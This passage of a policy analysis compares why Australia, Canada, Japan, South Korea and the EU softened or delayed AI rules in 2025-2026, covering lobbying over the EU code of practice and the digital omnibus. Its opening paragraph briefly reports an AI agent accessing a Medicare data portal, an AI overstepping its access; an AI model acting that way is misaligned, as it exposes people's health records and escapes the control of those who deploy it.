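In June 2026 Ayres still doubted that any act written that year would suit the technology of 2027. Within months his government had moved back towards binding rules. In September Prime Minister Anthony Albanese continued to call for guardrails after Trump rejected international cooperation to rein in AI, according to AAP News' *'Wait and see': PM unfazed by Trump call to let AI rip*. By 10 November he had proposed new safety mandates, the subject of The AIMN's *Monash experts* (2026). iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reports that the government also proposed an AI safety regulator after an AI agent accessed a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system.

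American opposition continued in 2026 but was clearly not enough to stop Australia. This counts against a simple version of Husic's account but not against the account itself, because a government may give way to a threat when few voters are paying attention and stand firm after an incident involving their health records. Productivity also remained weak, and that did not stop the proposals either. The difference in 2026 was that the dangers received more attention.

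On 20 November Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad, according to the Lowy Institute's *Australia wants to regulate AI the way it tamed social media*. If he imposed the tax, Australia would lose investment whether or not it regulated AI, so it would have less to gain from light rules.

### What four cases can prove

In the table below, evidence for a cause is strong where the dates fit and ministers, official documents or someone who took part in the decision named that cause. It is weak where the dates fit but little else supports the link, or where later events undermine it. It is absent where the dates or the content of the policy count against that cause.

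| Explanation | Canada | Japan | South Korea | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's return | Weak | Weak | Weak | Strong for the pause, weak for the final plan |
| DeepSeek's R1 | Weak | Absent | Weak | Weak |
| Weak growth or fear of falling behind | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Protecting a national champion | Weak | Weak | Weak | Absent |
| Less attention to catastrophe | Weak | Weak | Absent | Weak |
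| Company lobbying | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Rules not ready to apply | Weak | Weak | Strong | Weak |

Canada's ratings apply to its decision not to revive the bill, not to the bill's lapse, which was an accident. South Korea is rated "absent" for attention to catastrophe because it kept its new safety duties for the most powerful models. Australian officials argued that the guardrails needed more preparation, but Ayres's later doubts about any AI act make that seem less likely to be the main reason.

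Only the economic explanation has strong evidence behind it in all four countries. It explains well what they had in common, but not why South Korea kept a binding law while Australia abandoned its plan for one. The state of the law at the end of 2024 probably mattered more to that difference. South Korea would have needed a vote in parliament to repeal its act, so ministers softened it by decree, while Canada and Australia had no such act and could avoid one by doing nothing.

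The four cases rule out some simple claims about why allies changed course. South Korea passed its AI law a month after Trump's election, so his win did not stop every ally from legislating. Japan's advisers had given up on regulating large models before the panic over DeepSeek's R1, so a government could take that position without DeepSeek's influence. Australia, like Britain and Sweden, turned against new rules even though it had no company like Mistral to protect.

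Comparing the four countries cannot show how much each cause contributed, partly because their governments were watching one another. Solomon did not want Canada to regulate alone, Ayres was following other governments' responses, and Japan's ideas gained and lost favor along with those in Washington and Brussels. If American pressure changed policy in one country, that change could have influenced the others even if the US never threatened them.

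The records are also uneven. The table probably favours the economic explanation, since ministers give it most readily in public. Australia has the best evidence of American influence, partly because a minister there lost his job and was willing to talk about it. Canadian or Korean ministers may have had similar worries but not voiced them publicly.

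## 2025: what company lobbying did in the European Union

Lobbying is much better documented in the EU than in Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia, where the evidence is thin. Companies that lobby in Brussels declare their spending in a public register, commissioners and members of the European Parliament list their meetings, and many position papers are available online. In 2025 AI companies mainly lobbied over a code of practice for general-purpose models, which was still in draft, and over when the AI Act's rules would start to apply.

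### The code of practice

The AI Act describes the duties of general-purpose model developers in broad terms, and the code was meant to explain how to meet those duties. Signing was voluntary, but a developer that refused still had to obey the Act and show that its own methods worked equally well. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting from September 2024, and nearly 400 organisations took part.

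Developers had better access than everyone else. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, reported that developers attended separate workshops with the experts in charge, and that nearly half of those invited were American. According to the investigation, the other 350 or so organisations could not attend and never received the minutes they had been promised. In the larger meetings, they had to send questions in advance and could respond to speakers only with emojis. Google, however, complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other groups heavily outnumbered developers. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain thought the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the Act had not required the Commission to include campaign groups.

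The clearest sign of lobbying's influence is the change in how the drafts treated discrimination. The second draft listed "systemic" risks, such as nuclear risks or a loss of human oversight, separately from risks that developers only had to consider. In confidential papers to member states, Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask for large-scale illegal discrimination to be moved to the second list, and the third draft moved it. That draft also weakened the copyright rules by replacing a duty to check datasets obtained from others with "reasonable efforts" to get information about them.

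The identical wording proves that the two companies coordinated, but not that the experts followed them. The experts may have decided independently that discrimination depends on how people use a model. Still, they changed one specific item in the direction two large companies had just requested, which is better evidence of influence than a general similarity of views. In March, members of the European Parliament protested that the drafts were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" the law, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025).

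Developers could also threaten not to sign the code of practice. Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Oueslati complained in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) that some in the EU were treating American signatures as the measure of the code's success, which let companies use a refusal as leverage. They also accused the Commission of showing the latest text only to a few leading American companies. They thought the Commission had more bargaining power than it was using, because it could adopt the code without any company's signature.

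In February, Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, called the code "unworkable and infeasible", according to National Technology News' *Dozens Of European Companies Urge Delay To AI Act Implementation*. Meta refused to sign in July, even after the Commission said that signatories could opt out of individual chapters. Mistral and OpenAI said they would sign, according to MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025). Amazon, Google and Microsoft also signed. The concessions may have helped to win these other companies' signatures.

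*Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that in June the two campaign groups complained to the European Ombudsman about the consultants who helped to run the process. The lead contractor, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. This charge is weaker, because insiders told the groups that the consultants mostly prepared meetings and summarised comments, and a professor of public management they consulted said such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest.

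### American and European companies ask for a pause

Companies also wanted more time before the Act applied. Meta wanted a pause in implementing it. Facebook Germany's entry in the German lobby register, *Änderungen des EU KI-Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Kohärenz mit bestehenden EU-Rechtsvorschriften* (2025), shows that Meta sent a paper to the digital ministry on 19 May 2025 and to members of the German parliament four days later. On 26 June CCIA Europe, a trade association of mainly large American technology companies, called for a halt until all the missing guidance was ready, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act*.

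The European companies' letter followed at the start of July. Its organiser, the EU AI Champions Initiative, now lists 58 signatories, including the heads of Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz, Philips and Mistral. The signatories asked for a two-year pause, or "clock-stop", on the duties for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The duties for general-purpose models were due to start within a month, and the code meant to explain them had not yet been published.

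American and European companies therefore wanted much the same thing. This is surprising, because most of the European signatories buy general-purpose models rather than build them. A manufacturer that puts someone else's model into a hiring tool needs the developer's documentation to meet its own duties, so postponing the developers' rules could have made its work harder. The manufacturers may have accepted this to ally with developers such as Mistral, or they may have wanted to reopen the whole law, since they also asked for "further simplification". Mistral promised to sign the code about two weeks later, which suggests that it found the rules acceptable even though it had just asked to postpone them.

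The initiative is also less European than its name suggests. Communications of the ACM's *Can EU's €200B 'InvestAI' Initiative Close Europe's AI Gap* reports that General Catalyst, a Massachusetts investment firm, leads it, and that the New York investors Blackstone and KKR play important roles. Airbus and Philips have their own reasons to dislike compliance costs, so the letter was not just a front for American interests. The group had pledged €150 billion, three-quarters of von der Leyen's InvestAI plan. Nothing on the public record suggests that anyone made the pledge conditional on a pause, but the Commission had good reason to keep these companies happy.

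Smaller companies asked for less. In the *Joint Letter*, posted on the website of the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a small-business association, they sought to delay only the high-risk duties, until August 2027 at the earliest and at least six months after the standards and guidance were ready.

The Commission publicly turned the companies down. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters on 4 July that there would be no pause, because the deadlines were in the law, according to the transcript of the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025). He added that the Commission could discuss when signatories had to start following the code, and mentioned the simplification package due later that year. Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025) reported that another official told the Parliament in September that an "overall moratorium"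 was not under consideration. This did not rule out a partial delay, which the Commission proposed in November as part of the digital omnibus.

### Matching demands to the Commission's text

The most detailed case that companies shaped the omnibus is Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026), published in January. Both groups campaign against corporate influence, so they had a preferred answer, but they quote the documents, which readers can check. They compared eight of the Commission's proposed changes, five to privacy law and three to the AI Act, with passages from companies' letters, position papers and consultation responses. In *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026), The Good Lobby, another campaign group, counted seven changes that matched what large technology companies wanted. The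 exception appears to be a rule on automated decisions, where the researchers thought insurers had mattered most.

Their best example from the AI Act is about registration. A company whose product falls in a high-risk category, such as hiring, can decide for itself that the product poses no significant risk and so avoid the high-risk duties. Article 49(2) then requires it to list the product in a public EU database, where outsiders can see that it has claimed the exemption. Dot Europe, a trade association whose members include the big American platforms, argued that a company that had given concrete reasons for its decision should not have to register. The Commission proposed to delete Article 49(2), which would have had that effect. DIGITALEUROPE had gone further and asked the EU to abolish compulsory registration and the databases altogether. The Commission's proposal would have met only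 part of that request, because products that companies accepted were high-risk would still have gone into the database.

Some of the Commission's other proposals match company requests less closely. Under EU privacy law, people can ask a company for a copy of the data it holds on them. Google wanted companies to be able to refuse, or charge a fee, when answering would take disproportionate effort. The Commission instead proposed letting them do so when someone was abusing the right for purposes other than protecting their data. The German government had also lobbied for a change to the article of the law that grants this right.

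Even an exact match shows only that a company and the Commission wanted the same thing. Von der Leyen had been promising to cut reporting duties since 2023, and a compulsory database entry for products exempt from the main rules was an obvious candidate. The Commission had also invited suggestions for simplifying digital law, and many of the quoted demands come from the replies. If officials took an idea from one of those replies, the company did influence them, but in a way that consultations are meant to allow.

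It is hard to credit any one group with the delay to the high-risk duties, because so many people wanted it. Earlier that summer, the Polish government had suggested using "stop the clock" laws on the AI Act, according to Pinsent Masons' *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and 'high-risk' AI* (2025). Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, had linked a possible delay to late standards. The signatories of the July letter welcomed "recent discussions" about postponement, so they knew the debate had already begun.

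Another weakness of the method is that it works backwards from what the Commission proposed. There are so many position papers that a researcher could probably find a company that had asked for almost any relaxation of the rules. A fairer test would list companies' demands first, then count how many succeeded, and do the same for consumer groups and trade unions. Nobody seems to have done this for the omnibus, but the main demands on the AI Act give a rough idea of the result.

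| Demand | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Postpone the high-risk duties | Meta, CCIA Europe, DIGITALEUROPE, the July signatories, small firms | Mostly granted: 16 months for stand-alone systems and 12 for regulated products, where the July letter asked for 24 |
| Start the high-risk duties only a set time after the standards are ready | CCIA Europe, DIGITALEUROPE, small firms | Refused: the final law has fixed dates |
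| Postpone the general-purpose duties | Meta, CCIA Europe, the July signatories | Refused |
| End registration for products that companies exempt themselves | Dot Europe | Proposed by the Commission, then reversed |
| Abolish compulsory registration | DIGITALEUROPE | Refused |

The registration example counts against the theory that companies wrote the law. Von Eynern and Schnock, in *KI-Lobbying im transatlantischen Vergleich*, note that negotiators for the Parliament and the member states restored the registration duty but kept the delay. Companies also kept asking for more. An unsigned paper filed in the German lobby register in March 2026, *Strengthening the EU AI Framework for Innovation and Clarity*, called for a pause in the whole Act, including the general-purpose rules, until at least August 2028. Meta complained that the omnibus "falls significantly short". Lobbyists have good reason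 to sound disappointed, so the complaint proves little, but the table shows that some company requests were refused.

The companies' one large success was postponing the high-risk duties. This demand had the widest support, with American and European companies, small firms and several governments all behind it. Timing may also have mattered. In July 2025 the general-purpose rules were due to take effect within weeks, which left too little time to pass a law stopping them, while the high-risk duties were more than a year away.

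### The companies' case and the Commission's answer

The July signatories complained of "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex" rules. They gave no estimate of compliance costs and cited no survey, so their letter is a statement of opinion by people who would have to pay those costs. Hugo Weber of Mirakl, a French e-commerce software company that signed the letter, was more specific. He told the start-up news site Sifted that his company was comfortable with 90 per cent of the Act. One of his remaining problems was the legal definition of a "provider" and a "deployer". The Act gives different duties to providers, which supply AI systems, and deployers, which use them.

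Lawyers at Pinsent Masons had some sympathy for the signatories. Nils Rauer said they did not dispute the need for regulation and mainly wanted legal certainty. His colleague Anna-Lena Kempf pointed out that every new law is uncertain at first because no court has interpreted it yet. Her point counts against a general pause, since courts cannot interpret duties that have not taken effect, but it is a weaker answer to the small firms' complaint that the tools they needed to comply did not exist.

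When critics accused the Commission of giving companies too much influence, it mostly pointed to the number of people it had consulted. Regnier called the drafting of the code "very inclusive" and said more than 1,000 stakeholders had contributed. That doesn't answer the objection that developers had their own workshops. The preparation of the omnibus wasn't balanced either. According to LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), 114 of the 138 participants in the Commission's five "reality check" workshops were companies and 9 were civil society organisations.

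It was reasonable to invite mostly companies, because they know best where two laws ask for the same document, but they are less likely to know what happens to a job applicant whom a faulty system rejects. An impact assessment could have weighed both, but von Eynern and Schnock write that the Commission did not carry one out, saying the changes were only technical. The Commission therefore gave up its best chance to show that it had its own reasons for the changes.

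### Money and meetings

The digital industry's declared spending on EU lobbying rose by about a third, from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025. *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (Kroet, 2025) reported that Meta spent the most, at €10 million. *Big Tech has allocated 151 million euros to undermine EU legislation* (Marinescu, 2025) reported that large technology companies had 146 meetings with the Commission and 232 with members of the Parliament in the first half of 2025. Across all industries, companies and business associations accounted for 69 per cent of meetings with commissioners' private offices in 2025. The share with non-governmental organisations fell to 16 per cent, from 22 per cent under the previous Commission.

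The €151 million covers lobbying on every digital law, including those on privacy and online platforms, so it does not show how much companies spent on AI. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent a little over €35 million of the total, according to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*. Companies report these figures themselves, and LobbyControl warns that the register contains many errors. In its 2026 review of 189 companies and associations that declared at least €1 million, it found 16 whose figures looked implausibly high.

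More lobbying spending does not reliably produce weaker laws. Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025) reports that the industry's budget grew from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023. In those years, the EU adopted strict new rules for online platforms and agreed on the AI Act. The budget grew more after 2023, but companies may have spent more because they saw that the Commission had become receptive. LobbyControl itself calls companies' growing access both a cause and a reflection of the EU's agenda.

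### Access in Britain

Comparable figures do not exist for Britain. The British lobbying register covers only consultants who lobby for clients, so companies' own staff do not have to join it, and nobody has to declare spending. Departments publish lists of ministers' meetings, usually with a few words on each meeting's subject. A text-matching study of the AI bill is also impossible, because ministers never published a draft.

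Clifford's commission to write the AI plan, Gurr's appointment to the competition authority and the agreement with Anthropic suggest that technology companies and investors were close to the British government. But there is no public evidence that any company asked ministers to drop the bill. Ministers could fear putting off AI companies, as The Guardian's source said they did, without any company contacting them. Lobbying registers don't record this kind of influence, so the shortage of British evidence doesn't show that companies had less power in London than in Brussels.

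Copyright allows a more direct comparison between Britain and Brussels. In Britain, well-known musicians fought the government's plan in public and the companies lost. In Brussels, the experts softened the code's copyright rules in the third draft, after workshops that authors' groups could not attend. On registration, companies briefly won in a Commission draft but lost once the Parliament and member states had debated it. In all three episodes companies did better before the argument became public, though three are too few to prove much.

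### Who moved first

LobbyControl dates the attack on the EU's digital rules from Draghi's report of September 2024 and writes that technology lobbyists "quickly caught on to the new political wind". Less than two weeks after the report, Meta coordinated an open letter called "EU needs AI". LobbyControl's account suggests that companies took advantage of a change that politicians had begun, and it is more believable because the group usually stresses corporate power.

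Von Eynern and Schnock, writing for a foundation close to Germany's Social Democrats, date the companies' influence earlier. They accept that weak growth and international tensions helped to change the Commission's mind, but they also credit lobby groups for Google, Meta and Amazon, which had argued for years that regulation harmed innovation. Draghi could have absorbed that argument before he wrote his report. The theory is plausible but very hard to test, because many economists and politicians came to the same view independently. Anyone who accepts it must also explain why the campaign had so little effect on the platform laws of 2022, when companies were already making the same argument.

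Companies were among the first to ask for a pause in the AI Act, though not the very first. Bloomberg reported in late April 2025 that American diplomats had written to the Commission to criticise the code and press for a pause in the Act. Meta's paper reached Berlin three weeks later. By then the EU had already paused its own environmental reporting rules, so the idea was not new.

Lobbying therefore probably did not begin the EU's shift to growth. It helped turn a vague promise of simpler rules into a specific request for more time, and its clearest effect was on details, especially in the code. Private records could still change this judgment. The Irish Times (2026) reported in January that the Commission had spent a year resisting a request to release Virkkunen's correspondence with Meta, Google and other American companies. Those letters might show whether the companies proposed a delay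 limited to the high-risk duties or first heard of it from her officials.

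## November 2025 to July 2026: the European Union delays its high-risk rules

On the evening of 11 February 2025, the day of Vance's speech in Paris, the European Commission published a work programme that listed its proposed AI Liability Directive for withdrawal, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes to withdraw its proposal for an AI Liability Directive*. Nine months later it proposed the AI omnibus, which postponed parts of the AI Act. Lawmakers adopted the omnibus in July 2026. Both times, officials gave a practical reason, and critics suspected that Brussels was giving way to Washington.

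### The Liability Directive

The Commission had proposed the directive in September 2022 to make it easier to sue over harm from AI. It would have let courts order companies to disclose technical documents, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). If a victim proved fault and damage, the court could also have presumed that the fault caused the damage, unless the company showed otherwise.

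The Commission said it dropped the AI Liability Directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", but work on the directive was still under way. In July 2024 the Commission had sent lawmakers a version updated to match the final AI Act, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. Axel Voss, who led the Parliament's work on the directive, published a timetable on 21 January 2025 for adopting it within about a year. A six-week consultation opened on 3 February, according to Inside Global Tech's *The Future of the AI Liability Directive* (2025), and the Commission announced the withdrawal eight days later.

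Datta and Hartmann (2025), in *Commission withdraws AI liability directive after Vance attack on regulation*, reported that the Commission added the directive to its list of withdrawals in the final version of its programme. That suggests a late decision and is the best evidence that the mood in Paris mattered. But Vance had not criticised the directive by name, as he had other EU laws, and it was in trouble long before he spoke. The Parliament's internal market committee had called it premature and unnecessary and wanted the lead committee to reject it. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, member states had held only preliminary discussions after more than two years. The EU had also just extended its ordinary product liability rules to software, which reduced the need for the directive.

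According to the same page, Poland, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2025, wanted to continue the talks. The Commission's forecast of deadlock was therefore reasonable but untested. The forecast helps explain why the directive was easy to drop, but it is a weaker explanation of why the Commission dropped it that week. A simpler explanation for the timing is that the Commission used the work programme to announce its plans to simplify EU law, and a stalled proposal was an obvious cut. The Commission formally withdrew the directive in October 2025.

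### Eight months from proposal to law

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed tying the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of technical standards or other compliance tools. Once it confirmed that these were available, companies would have had six months to comply for stand-alone systems and twelve for systems inside regulated products. If the tools never became available, the duties would still have started, in December 2027 and August 2028 respectively. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from the Parliament's research service, describes this mechanism.

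Member states agreed their negotiating position on 13 March 2026. They reached a deal with the Parliament on 7 May after nine hours of talks, according to Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026). The Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The text took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties for stand-alone systems would have begun.

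The negotiators removed the link to the standards and fixed the dates at the latest ones the Commission's proposal allowed. The table gives the dates before and after the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Rule | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring, credit and policing tools | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
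| High-risk systems in machinery | 2 August 2027 | Moved to the EU's machinery law, with equivalent rules due by 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-made content, for generators already on sale before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on "nudifier" systems and on AI-made child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |

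The delay will last much longer than sixteen months for some products. The high-risk duties do not apply to a system that was already on the market when they began, unless its maker significantly changes the design. A company that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling it unchanged for years without meeting them. The AI Act already contained this exemption, but lawmakers extended it to more systems by moving the date. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

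### Which standards were late

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write the standards for the AI Act together. If a company follows a standard that the Commission has approved, the authorities have to prove that its system breaks the law, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity.

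The European Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them finished by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline, and in the second quarter of 2025 the Commission gave them until August 2026, the month in which the first high-risk duties were to apply. Even if the standards bodies had met the new deadline, companies would have had no time to put the standards into practice.

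By September 2025 the standards bodies did not expect to meet their deadline. They told national officials that the first standards would probably arrive in the third or fourth quarter of 2026. Their slides, the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), are unusually good evidence because their circulation was restricted. They show that governments were hearing privately about the problem two months before the Commission proposed a delay, so nobody invented it afterwards when lawmakers gave it as their public reason. The slides do not show how much weight ministers gave it.

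According to the slides, the standards were late because the subject was new, participants from more than 20 countries had to reach consensus, and many of the experts had never drafted a standard. Smith, a specialist in AI standards, adds that the standards bodies had limited resources and a tight timetable from the start.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures. They asked a small group of experts to finish the six most delayed drafts, and decided to skip the usual final vote on a draft if the public consultation went well. They aimed to have the whole set of standards ready by the fourth quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

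The first standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, or how a company organises and documents its work on an AI system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication on 30 July 2026, three days after the omnibus took effect. The standard gained legal force on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. That was ten weeks after the original starting date, and EN 18286 was only one of a large set of standards.

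The standards are voluntary, so a company could have complied without them. A bank with a big legal department could have written its own method for checking a credit model and defended it. A small firm would have found that harder, and might not have learned that an authority disagreed until it faced an investigation. An international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, already existed, but the European Commission says its goals and definitions do not match the Act's. The Swedish employers' confederation, Svenskt Näringsliv (2025), argued that companies had no practical and legally sound way to show that they complied. Employers would be expected to favour a delay, but the EU's data protection authorities also supported the omnibus's general aim of fixing problems with the Act's implementation, though they opposed several other parts of it.

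The length of the delay also fits the official reason. The Commission took about three months to give EN 18286 legal force after the standards bodies adopted it. If those bodies finish the remaining standards at the end of 2026 and the Commission is equally quick, the standards will take effect around the end of March 2027. Under the original proposal, the stand-alone duties would then have started six months later, about two months before the date in the final law. Any further slippage would have removed that difference, so the fixed dates added little to the delay.

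### What late standards leave unexplained

Lawmakers also made changes that will last after the technical standards arrive. Since February 2025, the AI Act had required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough, a duty that did not depend on the standards. The Commission wanted to free companies from this duty entirely, but lawmakers kept a weaker version. Companies must support staff training but need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

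According to Niestadt, the Commission estimated that its omnibus proposal would save companies up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs, including €222.75 million from the change on staff training. The later dates for high-risk systems would save between €68 million and €204 million. Late standards explain the delay, but by the Commission's estimates it would save companies less than the training change, which late standards do not explain.

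Lawmakers also gave mid-sized companies some concessions previously limited to small ones. They narrowed the definition of a safety component, so that AI which only makes a product more convenient or efficient does not count as high-risk if its failure would endanger nobody. The simplification programme that followed Draghi's report seems to explain these changes much better than a shortage of standards does. In the Parliament's press release on the deal, Arba Kokalari, one of the two members who led the Parliament's work, said that Europe needed to promote innovation and make it easier to build AI.

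Lawmakers blamed two delays that the EU's own institutions had caused. Member states were slow to appoint national authorities, and the Commission was late in writing guidance.

### The governments that asked for more time

Member states began to ask for a delay about five months before the Commission proposed one. Ministers discussed the AI Act in Luxembourg in early June 2025. Jan Kavalírek, the Czech deputy industry minister, wanted a two-year delay for every part of the act not yet in force. Spain's digital minister, Óscar López, said his country supported simpler rules but not deregulation, according to IAPP's *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*. Polish officials were also open to a delay, according to VinciWorks' *Growing pressure to delay EU AI Act as member states speak out*.

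Poland was less hostile to AI law than that might suggest. A few months earlier, it had wanted to keep working on the Liability Directive. In June it named simpler digital rules as a priority, citing innovation and the burden on small businesses. A government could consistently support further work on a proposed law while wanting to delay an adopted one until companies could comply with it.

Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told the same ministers that a partial delay should remain an option in case the standards and guidance came late, according to Roccia's *A view from Brussels*. Her spokesman's statement in July that there would be no pause therefore ruled out only stopping the duties about to begin, since she had already described the conditions for delaying later ones.

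Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, was the first head of government to ask for a pause. He told his parliament that it was confusing for the Act to take effect without common standards, according to Biometric Update's *Should the EU put a pause on rolling out the AI Act?*. His office confirmed on 25 June that he would raise the pause with other leaders that week, according to Privacy Daily's *Sweden Confirms Push for AI Act Pause; EC Hints at Simplifying Measure* (2025). In July he wrote to von der Leyen asking for a grace period, fewer overlapping rules and a reform of the telecoms sector, according to MLex's *Sweden has wishlist for EU digital, AI laws simplification package* (2025). The letter became public in September, when MLex obtained it.

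Germany and France called for a delay later and had more influence. At a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin on 18 November 2025, the French digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, said that both governments wanted to delay the high-risk duties by a year (Brandstätter 2025, *12-month delay for EU AI Act's high-risk regime*). Germany had already called for a one-year delay (CADE, *France joins Germany in calling for a one-year pause*). The Commission published its proposal the next day, so the French announcement came too late to shape the text, but it showed the Commission that the two largest member states would probably vote for the proposal.

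Le Hénanff's case rested on competition as well as standards. The Euronews story *France and Germany support simplification push for digital rules* (Armangau and Genovese, 2025) reports that she complained of uncertainty in the Act, but also said that America and China were leading the AI race and that Europe could not risk hindering its own companies. In 2023 France had objected to rules for companies that build models, chiefly Mistral. Now it was asking for relief for the far larger number of companies that use AI in hiring, lending or medicine. A delay satisfied France as well as Sweden, which had argued from standards.

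### What Washington asked for

On 7 November 2025, twelve days before the proposal, the Financial Times reported that the Commission planned to pause parts of the AI Act under pressure from technology companies and the Trump administration. According to Sultan's *EU weighs pausing parts of landmark AI act*, a senior EU official told the newspaper that Brussels had been "engaging" with the administration on adjustments to the Act and other digital laws.

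The most direct evidence that the two sides discussed the omnibus before it appeared is a single word, "engaging", from an unnamed official. It could mean that the Commission negotiated the text with American diplomats, or that it told them what was coming so that they would stop complaining. On the record, the Commission's spokesman told Fortune that officials were still considering a delay to targeted parts of the Act and had decided nothing (Nolan, 2025, *EU considers weakening landmark AI Act*).

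On 24 November the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, explicitly linked trade to technology rules. He told Bloomberg Television that if the EU rolled back its rules, "we will come up with a cool steel and aluminum deal" (Bloomberg, *Lutnick Says EU Must Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs*, 2025). The United States was then charging a 50 per cent tariff on European steel and aluminium. Teresa Ribera, a vice-president of the Commission, answered the same day that the digital rulebook was "not up for negotiation" (Bloomberg, *EU Rejects US Demand to Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs*, 2025).

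Lutnick made his offer five days after the Commission had proposed the omnibus, so it cannot have caused the proposal. It might have helped the text through the Council, since he met Virkkunen and the trade ministers of all 27 countries that day. But the American delegation complained about a different law. *US administration presses EU for big-tech* (De La Feld, 2025) reports that Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, named the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms favour their own services. He said that its thresholds caught almost only American companies.

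Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, took the same line in Brussels on 1 April 2026, while the omnibus was still under negotiation. He said that removing the Digital Markets Act would solve "90 percent of issues" in transatlantic cooperation on AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *U.S. Official to Europe* (2026). He also called the AI Act a sweeping framework for an industry that Europe did not yet have. *DMA is biggest source of friction between US and EU* (Comte, 2026) also reports that he attacked the AI Act but ranked the Digital Markets Act first. The US government objected most to the fines under the Digital Markets Act.

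### What the EU left alone

The EU did not delay the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, which fall mainly on American developers. In the Act's list of starting dates, the omnibus replaces point (a), on banned uses, and point (c), on high-risk systems, but leaves point (b), on general-purpose models, unchanged. Both the duties and their enforcement therefore began on schedule. If American pressure had decided which rules the EU relaxed, these duties should have been among the first.

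The Commission could have used its own delay as an excuse to postpone these duties. Its code of practice for the models, due on 2 May 2025, was still unpublished weeks before the duties were to apply, according to a Reuters story carried by the American radio station KFGO. The Commission published the code in July and did not postpone the duties.

The omnibus also gave the Commission more power over large developers. Its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, gained sole authority over products built on such a model where the same corporate group makes both, as with ChatGPT. There are some exceptions for sectors that have their own regulators. The office can inspect premises, copy data and impose fines, and it can add daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of a company's average daily income or turnover. Large companies did not necessarily lose by this, since they may prefer one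 regulator in Brussels to 27 national ones. But if the omnibus was meant as a concession to the US government, which complains about fines, giving the office these powers was an odd choice.

One postponement did help American developers directly, but it became shorter with each version of the text. The draft leaked to the Financial Times would have delayed fines for breaking the transparency rules, which include a requirement to mark AI-made content, until August 2027. The Commission then proposed giving developers until February 2027 to mark content from systems already on sale. Lawmakers shortened this to December 2026.

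Lawmakers also added the ban on "nudifier" apps, which the Commission had not proposed. From December 2026 nobody may sell an AI system intended to produce realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent, or to produce child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers systems not meant for this purpose if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the maker has no reasonable safeguards, so it can apply to ordinary image generators, including American ones. Growth was evidently not the lawmakers' only aim, although this harm was unusually easy to agree on.

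The EU also kept the Digital Markets Act, the law that Washington complained about most. On 28 April 2026, four weeks after Helberg's speech, the Commission completed a review of the act and concluded that it was too early to amend it, according to Perkins Coie's *The European Commission's First Review of the Digital Markets Act*. On 23 July the Commission fined Google €890 million under the act: €460 million for favouring its own services in search results and €430 million for restricting how app developers could steer customers to offers outside its app store. The next day, as the omnibus appeared in the EU's official gazette, Trump promised an investigation under Section 301, the trade law he had used to impose tariffs on China in 2018.

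American pressure may still have had an effect, despite the Google fine. A government under pressure may concede what it least minds giving up, and Sweden, Germany and France already wanted the delay. The Commission might also have fined Google sooner or more heavily without the threat of tariffs. Küsters (2026), in *Making Enforcement Negotiable?*, asks whether enforcement of the Digital Markets Act had itself become open to bargaining. But the EU made its largest concession on rules that were a secondary American complaint, then provoked Trump over the main one, which is hard to explain if Washington dictated the omnibus.

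The explanations for the shift to growth lead to different expectations about what the EU would relax.

| Explanation | What it would predict | What happened |
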